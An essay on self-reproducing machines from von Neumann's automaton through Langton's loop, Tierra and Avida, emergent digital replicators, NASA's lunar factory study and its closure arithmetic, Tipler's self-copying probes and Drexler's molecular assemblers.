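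The first working version came some forty years after the manuscript. Pesavento, in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995), describes a constructor that he first ran in 1994 with Renato Nobili of the University of Padua. They changed the rule because wires can't cross on a flat grid. Von Neumann had worked around this by sending messages along a single shared line, each with its own code, and placing decoders at the exits to pick out the right ones. This works if messages don't overlap, but it takes up a lot of room. Pesavento gave the confluent cell three extra states so that two signals could cross, which brought the automaton's total to 32 states. The cell can also store a single digit. His constructor is much smaller as a result, and it copies the tape before it builds the body.

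Pesavento gives timings for one demonstration, which lasted 449,127 steps. The machine spent about 62 per cent of them measuring and copying the tape. The object it built must have been small, because the machine uses five digits for each cell it builds and one pass along the tape took only about 140,000 steps. That is enough time to read fewer than 400 digits if every reading is a round trip. The demonstration therefore can't have been the constructor copying itself, which would take vastly longer. The program also doesn't test von Neumann's rule exactly as he wrote it, although its main operations correspond to his. *From Idea to Reality* mentions several newer versions.

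Edgar Codd, who later invented the relational database, reduced the number of states to eight in his 1965 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan. Pesavento notes that this made the constructor more complicated. In *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer* (2010), Tim Hutton corrected four faults that would have stopped Codd's machine from working and laid out the whole machine in software. Its body has more than 45 million non-blank cells, and its tape is 208 million cells long. Hutton estimated that it would need at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ steps to reproduce, which would take more than fifty years at a billion steps per second.

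### Copying without a universal constructor

Self-copying can be much simpler than this. Burks gave the extreme example of a grid whose cells are either 0 or 1, and in which a cell becomes 1 if any neighbour is 1. A single 1 then "reproduces" into all the cells around it. To exclude such cases, Burks required a self-reproducing automaton to be a universal computer as well.

Christopher Langton, a pioneer of artificial life research, thought this requirement was too strict, since no known living thing would meet it. His *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (1984) presented an 86-cell loop that copies itself in 151 steps, in an eight-state cellular automaton adapted from Codd's.

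The loop is a square ring of wire inside a protective sheath, with an arm sticking out at one corner. A train of signals circulates in the ring, most of them meaning "extend" and the last two together meaning "turn left". Where the arm leaves the ring, each signal splits into two copies, one that continues around the ring and one that travels down the arm. At the tip, each "extend" signal makes the arm one cell longer, and the "turn left" pair bends it. Each circuit of the signals produces one side of a new square. After four sides the arm runs into itself, and the collision closes the new ring, with the signals that serve as its instructions already inside, and cuts it off from its parent.

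Langton's loop keeps the main idea of von Neumann's scheme but does without a universal constructor. It uses the same signals twice: it follows them as instructions at the tip of the arm and copies them at the junction. This makes it hard to argue that self-copying is impressive in itself, or that it requires a machine anywhere near as complicated as von Neumann's.

The usual reply is that von Neumann wanted more than copying, while Langton's loop makes only loops. At the start of his manuscript, von Neumann asked whether a self-reproducing automaton could also perform other tasks, such as building other machines to order, and whether construction could progress from simpler types to more complicated ones. *From Idea to Reality* cites this page of the manuscript for the view that he saw self-reproduction as a way to get machines complex enough to solve practical problems. Ferrarini (2025),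 in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automaton*, instead sees the work as a departure from von Neumann's engineering aims, because answering these questions would not have improved the computers of the day. The page supports the reply to Langton, since its questions concern machines that do other work and develop further, but it doesn't say what the more complicated machines would be for.

The reply is stronger for other work than for evolution. The finished design can build any passive machine whose description it receives. Von Neumann promised only a limited answer on evolution because he thought the question needed to be formulated more clearly, particularly what it means for one automaton to be more "efficient" than another. Nobody had watched a population of these machines evolve, and they would be poorly suited to such an experiment because each generation takes billions of steps.

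### What the grid leaves out

Like the floating machine, the grid machine needs no fuel, and the small loop that sends out 10000 will run forever. It also doesn't have to find its parts, as the floating machine did, because every blank cell can become any part on command. Von Neumann assumed this ability and explained only how to organize it.

The grid machine can't repair itself either, so it depends on every cell following the rule perfectly. If the last pulse of 1111 goes missing, the cell becomes a special arrow pointing down instead of a confluent cell, and the constructor can't detect the error. Pesavento concludes that rigid determinism and lack of fault tolerance make these machines poor models of living things. Von Neumann had lectured in January 1952 on how to build reliable systems from unreliable components. According to Burks, he hoped eventually to study reproduction and evolution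 in a grid whose cells behave partly at random, but he never designed a self-reproducing machine for such a grid.

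## The level of complexity above which machines can build better machines

Before he started on the grid design, von Neumann argued that machines above a certain level of complexity can build machines more complex than themselves, while machines below it can only build simpler ones. He made this claim in the Hixon lecture of September 1948 and again, more boldly, at Illinois in December 1949. It goes further than the finished grid design, which shows that a machine can build its equal.

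| | Hixon lecture, 1948 | Illinois lectures, 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the level | Machines can "probably" make only simpler machines | Machines make only simpler machines |
| Above the level | Machines that copy themselves, "or even construct higher entities, become possible" | Each machine can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself" |
| Where the level lies | "A certain minimum level" | A number of parts, probably in the millions |
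| How complexity behaves above it | "Self-supporting and even increasing" | "Explosive" |

The later wording is also less reliable. Von Neumann published the Hixon lecture himself with light editing, whereas "explosive" comes from the faulty Illinois transcript, which he never corrected. He also hedged both versions. In 1948 he said that above the minimum level the downward tendency "ceases to be universal", which means only that some machines escape it. In 1949 he said that building could become explosive "if properly arranged". He did not claim in either passage that a machine above the level will build a better one.

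"Critical size" and "explosive" are also terms from nuclear physics, and von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb. In a lump of uranium below the critical size, each generation has fewer neutrons than the last, and above that size each has more. He may or may not have had this comparison in mind. Physicists can calculate how fast a chain reaction grows from the number of neutrons each fission releases and the share of them that cause another fission, but von Neumann had no such figure for machines.

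### From two convictions to a threshold

In the Illinois lecture, von Neumann described two conflicting intuitions about builders and their products, each of which seems obvious until one thinks of the other. Judging by machine tools, a product is always simpler than its builder, yet living things produce their equals and, over long periods, descendants far more elaborate than themselves. He considered whether a gene might need to supply only a few cues because it works inside another organism that supplies the rest. That might explain how a child grows, but it can't explain evolution as a whole, which started from simple things in lifeless surroundings.

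Von Neumann thought too little was known about organisms to settle the question with biology, so he turned to machines that people understand completely because they designed them. If even one such machine can build another as complex as itself, then it isn't a law of logic that machines can only build simpler machines.

Von Neumann's self-copying design is a counterexample to the rule that a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. He conceded that no unit of the design breaks the rule alone, because the constructor A needs a description as complex as its product, and two copies of a tape are of no higher order than one. The rule fails only when A, the copier B and the controller C work together on a description of themselves. If the description of a further machine D is added, A+B+C builds A+B+C+D, which has more parts than its builder.

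This argument refutes the claim that every machine makes only simpler machines, but it does not establish a threshold. For that, von Neumann would have needed to show that no machine below a certain size can build its equal, and he offered no proof. He relied on ordinary experience with machine tools and on a parallel with computing, where a machine must reach a definite level of complexity before longer instructions can make up for its simplicity. He said that he had no good estimate of the number of parts at the threshold and that producing one would be laborious.

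Later examples cast doubt on the figure of millions of parts. Langton's loop copies itself with 86 cells, and a program in Avida needs 15 instructions. Von Neumann's point that the number depends on how one defines the parts explains some of the difference. An Avida instruction can do a lot because the simulated processor that executes it provides most of the machinery. But if the choice of parts can change the number by a factor of a hundred thousand, the threshold depends on the parts and the task, and there is no single level that machines in general have to pass.

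### Two measures of complexity

Von Neumann called complexity "complication" and used the word in two ways. His preferred meaning was "the potentiality to do things". A machine is complicated in this sense if it can perform difficult and involved operations, however many parts it has. When he stated the threshold, he switched to what he called the crudest possible standard, the number of elementary parts.

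The number of parts in an object does not determine what it can do. A heap of ten million girders has more parts than a 1940s computer but can do nothing. Langton's loop can copy itself but has almost no potentiality to do anything else, so its low potentiality is a better reason than its number of parts for putting it below the threshold.

Counting parts at least allows some arithmetic. Suppose A+B+C has a million parts, D has a thousand, and the tape needs two parts for every part it describes. The parent is A+B+C with a tape that describes A+B+C+D.

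| Generation | Parts in the machine | Parts in the tape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1,000,000 | 2,002,000 | 3,002,000 |
| Child | 1,001,000 | 2,002,000 | 3,003,000 |
| Grandchild | 1,001,000 | 2,002,000 | 3,003,000 |

The child has a thousand more parts than its parent, but every later generation is the same size as the child. Moreover, von Neumann said that on any reasonable view the description of a thing is as complex as the thing, so the complexity of D was already present in the parent's tape. The machinery builds a working D from the description and passes it on. A theory of growing complexity would also have to explain how the description came to be on the tape, and this account does not.

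Von Neumann told his audience that these ideas would remain vague until someone defined complication correctly, which required first studying some critical examples in detail. He compared this to early physics, where people had to discuss simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they could extract the right concepts of energy and entropy.

A more complex machine also may not be a better one. In the fourth Illinois lecture, von Neumann insisted that calling an automaton good or bad is meaningless without specifying its surroundings. People survive well on the surface of the earth but would not survive at the bottom of the ocean. A child with a thousand more parts than its parent might be slower to build, easier to damage and worse at finding materials. Whether D is an improvement depends on the machine's environment, which the threshold argument leaves out.

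### From possible growth to actual growth

It is easy to make a machine that will eventually build things more complex than itself. If a simple counter attached to the constructor A writes out every possible tape in order, starting with the shortest, then A will build every machine it is able to build, given unlimited time and parts. These will include machines of any size and any degree of cleverness, but nearly everything A builds will be useless. A tape of 100 binary digits can describe only a very small machine, yet there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such tapes, and trying a billion of them every second would take about forty trillion years.

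So the difficulty is finding good descriptions, which nature does by selecting among inherited changes. The copying scheme does allow offspring to inherit changes to the tape. *From Idea to Reality* goes further and credits von Neumann with showing how offspring could perform more complex tasks than their parents. This is true if it means he showed how offspring would inherit a more complex D. But the scheme doesn't favour a random change that lengthens an arm over one that shortens it, so something outside the scheme has to select the better arm.

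Von Neumann thought of natural selection as that something, and wrote near the end of his opening chapter that conflicts between independent organisms might drive evolution in his models too, under conditions that "may be quite complicated ones". However, his design is meant to prevent such conflicts. A parent in the grid must place its offspring far enough away that the two never touch. If it has more offspring, it must follow arithmetical rules that keep all its descendants and their construction paths from interfering with one another. The surrounding area must also be free of other active machines. Where two families did meet, he expected "unforeseeable malfunctions". Such conflicts would probably damage the machines rather than select among them, at least until someone redesigned the machines to withstand them.

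Von Neumann also thought that unreliable parts limited how complex machines could become. In the fourth lecture, he calculated that a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each acting 100,000 times a second, could run for seven hours between errors only if a tube failed no more than about once in 10¹³ operations, and he didn't think tubes were that reliable. Engineers therefore built computers to stop at the first error so that someone could find and repair it, while organisms keep working and deal with errors later. For this reason among others, he suspected that artificial automata were "not too far from the limits of complication" unless people gained fundamental new insights, though he added that such statements can sound ridiculous five years later. By his count, the computers of 1948 had thousands or tens of thousands of parts, and the threshold was in the millions.

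The word "explosive" also doesn't specify how fast the population grows. In the manuscript, von Neumann distinguished a machine that builds one child and stops from a machine that keeps building. The population grows by only one machine per generation in the first case and faster in the second, but the grid limits its growth. An influence travels one cell per step, so after t steps a single cell can have affected at most 2t² + 2t + 1 cells, which is 221 cells after ten steps and 20,201 after a hundred. The number of machines therefore can't grow faster than the square of the time in the long run, however quickly they reproduce. A population growing at this limit would take about 1.4 times as long over each doubling as over the one before. This is slower than exponential growth, and it differs from growth toward a finite-time singularity, in which the doubling times get shorter.

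The same limit applies to the number of parts in any one machine. It comes from the flat grid, not from machines in general, but it means that von Neumann's own detailed model satisfies his claim about complexity without explosive growth in the ordinary sense.

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) describes a similar threshold in simulations of cultural change. Once the system passes it, the complexity of a society's technology can grow without a built-in limit. Depending on the settings, this growth either began late, happened very rarely and was slow, or began early and accelerated. Passing a threshold therefore does not determine which pattern follows. The difference depends on quantities that von Neumann never specified for his machines.

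### What the result adds

Even Burks, who completed von Neumann's design, found it hard to say what the result showed. He called it "obviously substantial" but saw that a careless statement of it would be trivial. His requirement that a self-reproducing machine also be a universal computer excludes the trivial cases, but it doesn't explain why a machine that reproduces should need to compute.

McMullin (2000), in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, argued that the puzzle comes from looking at the wrong problem. On his reading, von Neumann wanted to know how complexity could grow through evolution, and self-reproduction was part of the answer. The universal constructor helps with this problem because, unlike Langton's loop, it yields a whole family of self-reproducing machines, A+B+C+D, where D can be anything that A can build and that doesn't interfere with the rest.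 Since they all share the same A, B and C, a series of changes to the tape can lead from any member of the family to any other, including from one with a very simple D to one with a very complicated D.

The physicist Freeman Dyson had made much the same point in 1979. *From Idea to Reality* quotes him as saying that, to get from simple organisms to complex ones, evolution only has to "modify and extend the genetic instructions", not redesign the basic biochemical machinery.

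Rocha also reads the threshold as a requirement for evolution, but he defines it by how the machine is organized. A machine crosses it when it has a separate description that it both decodes and copies. This definition is more useful than a count of parts because it specifies what the parts have to do. However, it departs from von Neumann's own words in 1949, when he gave a number. It also can't be a requirement for every kind of evolution, since programs in Tierra and Avida evolve while copying themselves directly.

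McMullin's reading seems to me the best account of what the universal constructor is for. It fits the puzzle about builders and products that von Neumann raised in both lectures, and the question about evolution that he listed in the manuscript but largely left open. But the existence of a path through the family of machines doesn't guarantee that evolution will follow it. Every machine along the way has to survive and reproduce, and each more complex machine has to do at least as well as its simpler relatives. Otherwise the population stays at the same level of complexity or returns to a lower one.

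Rocha gives one reason why the complexity of self-replicating automata might not grow. He draws on the biophysicist Michael Conrad, who argued that the more exactly one can program a system, the less well it can evolve. In a cellular automaton every cell of the description matters, so nearly any random change does damage. The genetic code tolerates some misreadings because it uses 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids. Rocha thinks that designers could build similar redundancy into von Neumann's scheme, which would make the brittleness a fault of the versions people have built and not of the theory. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about machines that nobody had built when von Neumann described growth as explosive.

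### McCulloch adds learning

McCulloch, who had worked out the logic of idealized neurons with Pitts, heard the Hixon lecture and took part in the discussion afterwards. Four years later, in September 1952, he gave a talk in New York that restated the lecture's argument and added to it. The talk appeared in *Acta Biotheoretica* as *Toward some circuitry of ethical robots* (1956).

Most of McCulloch's paper concerns machines that play chess. He imagined a machine that wants to play and win, and an opponent who walks away whenever it makes an illegal move. The machine keeps whatever led to success and disrupts whatever led to failure, so it learns the rules without anyone telling it. He called such machines "ethical" because they learn proper conduct from others, whereas a machine programmed with the rules is merely "moral".

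Near the end, McCulloch described von Neumann's "fascinating proposal" that simple machines make simpler machines, but that this limitation disappears once a machine is complex enough. A Turing machine with an assembler and a tape duplicator could build another like itself. McCulloch added that, since the machine can learn, it "could make other machines better adapted to its environment", or machines that change as the environment changes.

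McCulloch based this on the fact that both the machine and the outside world can write on a Turing machine's tape, so experience may alter what the machine does next. A machine with a suitable program can therefore learn, but he didn't explain where that program would come from. He also didn't explain how a lesson learned by the parent gets into the description that the child receives, a step von Neumann would soon say needed much more analysis.

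Still, this comes closer than either of von Neumann's lectures to a machine that improves its offspring on purpose. In von Neumann's scheme, the parent builds D without understanding it and would build a worse D just as faithfully. The constructor also stays the same from one generation to the next. A machine of McCulloch's kind would use what it had found out. Even here, though, there is no suggestion that its offspring would be better at making such improvements, which is the feedback that I. J. Good later put at the centre of the intelligence explosion.

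McCulloch then applied the idea to the past, suggesting that one could regard "Man himself" as the product of a long line of robots, each made by simpler ones, going back to the "primordial slime". In support, he passed on an estimate from two colleagues, David Wheeler and Henry Quastler, that specifying von Neumann's machine would take about as much information as a large protein molecule can carry. He did not predict what machines would become.

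### Barricelli's number organisms

While von Neumann was working on his manuscript, Barricelli was already trying to observe complexity increasing. He arrived in Princeton in January 1953 and ran his experiments at night on the computer von Neumann's group had built, after its daytime defence work.

Barricelli's first experiments, in which numbers copied themselves along a strip of graph paper, met only the minimum conditions for evolution by natural selection. If two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there as a mutation. The strip settled into a stable state. Barricelli observed that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers", however many mutations occurred.

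In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, the English translation of his first paper on the subject, Barricelli (2026) proposed that at least one principle was necessary besides reproduction and inherited change. He took this principle from the theory that the genes of a cell descend from organisms that once lived separately. He changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby. The helper also determined where the copy went. Under these rules a number could not persist alone, and groups of numbers that supported one another spread along the strip.

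Barricelli called these groups symbioorganisms. According to *From Idea to Reality*, they reproduced, mutated, exchanged numbers with one another, repaired some kinds of damage and suffered from parasites. Over thousands of generations one dominant type gave way to another. When he set successful types against each other, he found that evolution had improved their ability to survive. (He didn't claim to have made life. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* he warned readers that his organisms were not living in the usual sense of the word.)

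In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli asked whether his symbioorganisms could learn to do something useful. On an IBM 704 in New York, two symbioorganisms competing for the same square had to play Tac Tix, a game in which players take turns removing counters from a board. A sequence of sixteen numbers in each organism served as its strategy, and the winner took the square. In several runs a growing share of the organisms came to play with some skill. In others they didn't, and in at least one a parasite disrupted its host's progress.

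These experiments come closer to von Neumann's question than anything he was able to run himself, and their results are mixed. Organization increased when numbers joined into groups, and skill increased in some runs. But Barricelli had supplied the ability to reproduce, the method of turning numbers into a strategy, and the game, so the organisms could get better at Tac Tix but could never start playing anything else. Barricelli seems to have recognized this limit, because in his last paper on the subject, in 1987, he proposed changes that would let the organisms evolve working structures of their own, such as membranes, though he left the programming to somebody else.

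### Tierra and Avida

Later experimenters had far more computing power and could use real programs in place of numbers. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions that copied itself through the computer's memory. Random errors altered the copies, and when the memory filled up, the system removed old and faulty programs. Ray (1991) reported in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance to them, and then programs evolved that exploited the parasites.

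Whether complexity grew in Tierra depends on which of von Neumann's measures one uses. The relations among the programs became much more intricate, but the programs themselves tended to shrink, because a shorter program takes less time to copy. One line got down to 22 instructions and could still reproduce without help. Measured by the number of parts, complexity fell, even though the original program was well able to build its equal.

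*The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes a cleaner test, run in Avida. The experimenters started 50 populations from a program that could only copy itself, and gave extra processor time to any program that could perform one of nine logical operations on the numbers it received. The hardest operation was "equals", which compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. The shortest program the experimenters could write by hand to perform it took 19 instructions.

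"Equals" evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The experimenters then ran 50 more in which they rewarded only "equals" and not the eight simpler operations, and it evolved in none of them. So random change and selection can produce a complex ability that nobody wrote into the program, but they did it by building on simpler abilities that had already been rewarded. Without the intermediate rewards, the path through the family of machines still existed, but no population reached the end of it. The experimenters had also drawn up the list of rewards in advance, and it contained nothing further for a program that could already do all nine operations.

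### Replicators from random programs

Like von Neumann, Ray and the Avida team began with a program that could already copy itself. Von Neumann treated the first self-reproducing organism in nature as a "peculiar accident" and thought many more would follow if the surroundings were reasonable. In recent experiments, self-replicators have repeatedly arisen without one being supplied at the start.

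*Computational Life* (2024), by researchers at Google and the University of Chicago, reports what happens when random programs interact. In its main setup, the computer joins two short programs end to end, runs the result as one program that can overwrite itself, and then separates the halves. None of the programs can copy itself at the start, and no score rewards one over another. Self-copying programs still tended to arise in several simple programming languages, even with background mutations switched off. A program that writes itself over its partner leaves two copies, so it spreads. More complex behaviour continued to appear after the first replicators took over.

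The replicators in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) also computed polynomials. The experiment began with grids of random programs. Each niche in a grid had a polynomial to compute, and programs that computed it correctly interacted with others more often. The system itself never copied programs. Over a million rounds, programs emerged that could both copy themselves and compute their niche's linear, quadratic or cubic polynomial. The two abilities supported each other, because good solvers that couldn't copy themselves were overwritten, and among programs that could, good solvers had more chances to do so.

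These results are evidence against the idea that a system must build up a lot of complexity before it can reproduce itself, at least in a world where copying a byte is a basic operation. They are less informative about what happens after self-reproduction begins, because experimenters supplied both the polynomials and the nine operations in Avida.

*The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) also provides direct evidence that self-replication and novelty need not go together. It tested 262,144 cellular automaton rules for self-replication and scored them on whether they kept producing new-looking patterns. The correlation was −0.002, so self-replication gave virtually no indication of whether a rule would keep producing such patterns. Many rules with self-replicating patterns were visually repetitive, and some rules kept producing novel patterns in which nothing copied itself. The score uses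 an image-recognition model to measure visual novelty, so it is a poor guide to what von Neumann meant by the potentiality to do things.

Researchers call the continued production of new and adaptive forms, with no built-in limit, open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out that they have not fully agreed on a definition, and some proposed measures make sense only within Avida. Von Neumann left an earlier form of this problem unsolved when he did not finish defining complication. Researchers agree more about what happens in practice. Biological evolution looks open-ended over geological time, while most artificial systems reach a plateau of complexity and stay there, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

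One response has been to design models without a limit on growth. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) discusses minimal models in which a hash function, a formula that turns any data into an arbitrary-looking number, gives a fitness score to every group of elements, whatever its size. Because there is always a larger group that might score higher, groups can keep growing. But the scores are arbitrary, and a high score doesn't give a group any additional abilities.

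## Self-replicating factories, probes and molecular machines

Barricelli and Ray wanted to watch evolution happen, while engineers wanted to use von Neumann's machine as a factory that could be shipped once to a remote place and multiply there. Taylor and Dorin call such machines "maker-replicators" and observe that their designers usually regard evolution as a danger, because machines that change over the generations may escape human control. Freitas and Merkle point out that if the extra machine D in von Neumann's scheme is a useful product, the system becomes a general-purpose factory that also copies itself.

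The kinematic model did not cover how to obtain parts, however. Von Neumann's machine floats among finished girders and muscles, which are not available in the sea or on the Moon. An engineer has to start from seawater or rock, so most of the machinery in these proposals turns raw materials into parts, a step that von Neumann left out.

### Machines as crops

In *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories who worked on the theory of automata, proposed self-replicating machines that would operate in the sea. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains that each plant would use sunlight to extract and purify materials from its surroundings, shape them into parts and assemble the parts into another plant. People would harvest the plants for their materials, such as magnesium from plants built mainly of it. Moore took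 from von Neumann the conclusion that a machine can build its equal, and added the steps of refining raw materials and making the parts.

Exponential growth also affects which products are worth harvesting. A plant that extracted gold would soon make gold so common that it would be worth little, whereas fresh water would stay useful in almost any quantity. Nations would also have to agree on who could grow and harvest the plants, and where.

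In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), Freeman Dyson imagined a solar-powered desert machine that builds copies of itself, mainly from the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rocks, and produces electricity and transmission lines. The descendants of one machine could generate ten times the total power output of the United States. Congress argues bitterly about whether to license it, and agrees on condition that each machine remembers the original landscape and restores it if the site is abandoned. The company behind the machine then sells developing countries an "egg machine" that grows within a few years into a complete set of basic industries.

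Dyson drew from von Neumann the lesson that the instructions can grow while the basic machinery stays the same, and the egg applies this lesson to economics. Neither Dyson nor Moore worked out how much such a machine would weigh or how long it would take to copy itself.

### NASA's lunar factory

A NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara tried to supply those numbers in 1980. Richard Laing, who led the team on replicating systems, had earlier designed abstract machines whose two halves inspect and rebuild each other. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would grow into a factory using only lunar soil and sunlight.

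Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the seed would work. Robots level the ground and melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which separates out the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication section casts parts and finishes them with lasers, and an assembly section turns the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells covers everything. The first factory is 120 metres across and needs about 1.7 megawatts. Its full description is 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes.

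The seed's weight of a hundred tons was partly a guess. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and some of the equipment in the design was already close to its smallest practical size, such as the acid plant, which has to weigh about a ton. Freitas and Zachary called their figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

The seed takes a year to set itself up and then makes 100 tons of its own components a year. If each factory builds one copy a year, there are 512 factories ten years after landing, with a total output of 51,200 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary also gave a much higher figure, about a million tons a year after ten years, by assuming that all the factories work together on one new factory at a time. The first copy then takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third, and so on, which gives about 12,000 factories after ten years. This is ordinary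 exponential growth with a doubling time of a little over eight months, although they called it "fast exponential". It is faster than in the first case because each new factory starts work as soon as it is finished instead of waiting for the end of the year.

Limited space could slow this down. Taneja and Walsh calculated that units packed side by side on a flat surface can multiply exponentially for only a few generations, after which growth becomes quadratic, as it does on von Neumann's grid. Freitas and Zachary answered that transport routes can keep the inner units supplied. This is right up to a point, but a factory 1,024 times as large as the seed would be nearly four kilometres across, and each metre of its edge would have to take in 32 times as much soil.

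The team based its ideal on von Neumann's universal constructor. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a "general product factory" that could make anything physically possible, using the materials of the planet it stands on. Much of the study concerns how much of itself such a factory could make.

### Closure

Closure is the share of its parts and materials that a self-replicating system can make itself. Suppose a 100-ton factory copies itself, and the number of factories doubles every year. After ten years there are 1,024 factories, and the 1,023 new ones weigh 102,300 tons in total. At 95 per cent closure, each new factory needs five tons of imported parts, so the imports total about 5,100 tons, half of them in the tenth year.

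| Closure | Imports for 1,023 new factories | New factories a year if imports stop at 100 tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tons | 10 |
| 95% | 5,115 tons | 20 |
| 99% | 1,023 tons | 100 |
| 99.9% | 102 tons | 1,000 |
| 100% | none | no limit from imports |

Closure of 95 per cent saves nearly 95 per cent of the freight, which may be very worthwhile. But if the number of factories is to double every year, imports must double too, so without full closure the growth rate depends on the outside supplier. If each new factory needs 5 tons of imports and the supplier can send only 100 tons a year, growth eventually becomes linear, at 20 factories a year.

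On the NASA team's schedule, which allows a year for setting up, there would be 511 new factories after ten years. The team advised that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the remainder from Earth as "vitamins", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The 511 factories would then need about 2,600 to 5,100 tons of vitamins, or 26 to 51 times the weight of the original seed.

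The team's closure percentages come from chemistry. For each element, they calculated how much soil a factory must process to obtain enough of it:

soil needed per kilogram of factory = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 6.8 per cent aluminium, and the team assumed that the plant would recover 93 per cent of each element. If aluminium makes up a tenth of the factory, each kilogram of factory needs about 1.6 kilograms of soil. Copper is much scarcer, at 14.4 parts per million, so a factory that is only a thousandth copper needs 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The plant can take all its elements from the same soil, so the total it needs is the amount for whichever element requires the most soil.

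| Assumed composition of the factory | Number of elements | Kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average mix of non-fuel materials that people use | 28 | 1,631 |
| The team's lunar design | 18 | 45 |

All three compositions reach 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The last few per cent require far more soil because they consist of rare elements. A factory designed around common elements needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, so it digs 4,500 tons a year to make 100 tons. With the mix of elements that US industry uses, it would dig nearly 300,000 tons.

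These figures measure whether the factory can obtain the right atoms, which is easier than making the right parts. A factory with plenty of pure silicon may still be unable to make a computer chip. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton University, sets the stricter standard that a factory must make every component and all the tools for making them. Freitas and Zachary tested for this by counting the extra parts that each part requires. If a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires half a new kind on average, those 1,000 require 500 more, which require another 250, and so on up to a total of 2,000. The total is 10,000 if the average is nine-tenths of a new kind, and it grows without limit if the average is one.

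The list of machines needed is finite, because the world economy's existing machines, with people's help, can make all the machines it uses. Freitas and Zachary admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Even with every element in stock, a factory must still control itself, produce enough energy, and make every part in sufficient numbers and fast enough.

Later planners have treated incomplete closure as a starting point. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes landing about 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years. People on Earth operate it by remote control at first, and the industry gradually makes more of its own equipment until it needs no imports. By then it weighs between 156 and 40,000 tons. This range represents fewer than four doublings of the landed mass at the low end and nearly twelve at the high end, so the model leaves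 a lot of room for disagreement about how well this would work.

### Probes that copy themselves

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, used replicating machines to argue that there is no other intelligent life in the galaxy. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), he imagined a spacecraft carrying a universal constructor with human-level intelligence. It would travel to another star, build copies of itself from the asteroids and planets there, and send them on to further stars. With rockets not much better than existing ones, such probes could cover the galaxy in less than 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. The civilization that built them would pay only for the first few. Since no probes have been found here, Tipler concluded that no civilization had sent any.

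Tipler took the universal constructor from von Neumann and called the result a von Neumann machine. The spacecraft, the human-level intelligence and the conclusion about aliens were later additions. Von Neumann's lectures and manuscript on automata contain no proposal for exploring space.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that machines which multiply without limit would threaten everyone, including their makers, because they would eventually convert whole worlds into more machines. A prudent civilization would therefore not build them, and would stop others from doing so. The absence of such machines would then be evidence of caution rather than of an empty galaxy.

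Arithmetic supports both sides. Making one probe for each of a hundred billion stars takes only 37 doublings. Freitas and Zachary mention an earlier interstellar probe design with a 433-ton seed, and one for every star would together weigh less than a millionth as much as the Moon. Tipler's plan therefore doesn't require the machines to consume much material. But a 100-ton machine that doubled every year without stopping would outweigh the Moon within 60 years.

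The disagreement is mostly about whether the probes would stop. A designer can write a limit into their instructions, but von Neumann's scheme passes on changes to the instructions, and a probe whose limit had failed would leave more descendants than one whose limit worked. Good error correction could make such failures extremely rare. Sagan and Newman's reply offers another possible explanation for the absence of probes, but it requires every capable civilization to hold back or be stopped for billions of years, while Tipler needed only one exception.

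### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler applied the idea of self-replication to molecular machines. He described an assembler, a machine that holds reactive molecules in chosen positions so that they bond where its instructions specify. It could build almost any stable structure, including another assembler, from a liquid containing simple chemicals. As evidence that programmable molecular machines are possible, Drexler cited the ribosome, which builds proteins from instructions. He took his parts from biology, but they are organized as in von Neumann's automaton, where a general constructor follows a stored description and also copies it for its offspring.

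Drexler's example is a replicator of a billion atoms in a bottle of chemicals. It places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator has become more than 68 billion. With enough chemicals, they would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days, but Drexler noted that the chemicals would run out long before then. The doubling time is short because a small replicator has little to build. Small size does not solve the problem of closure, since the bottle must still contain every molecule that the replicator cannot make.

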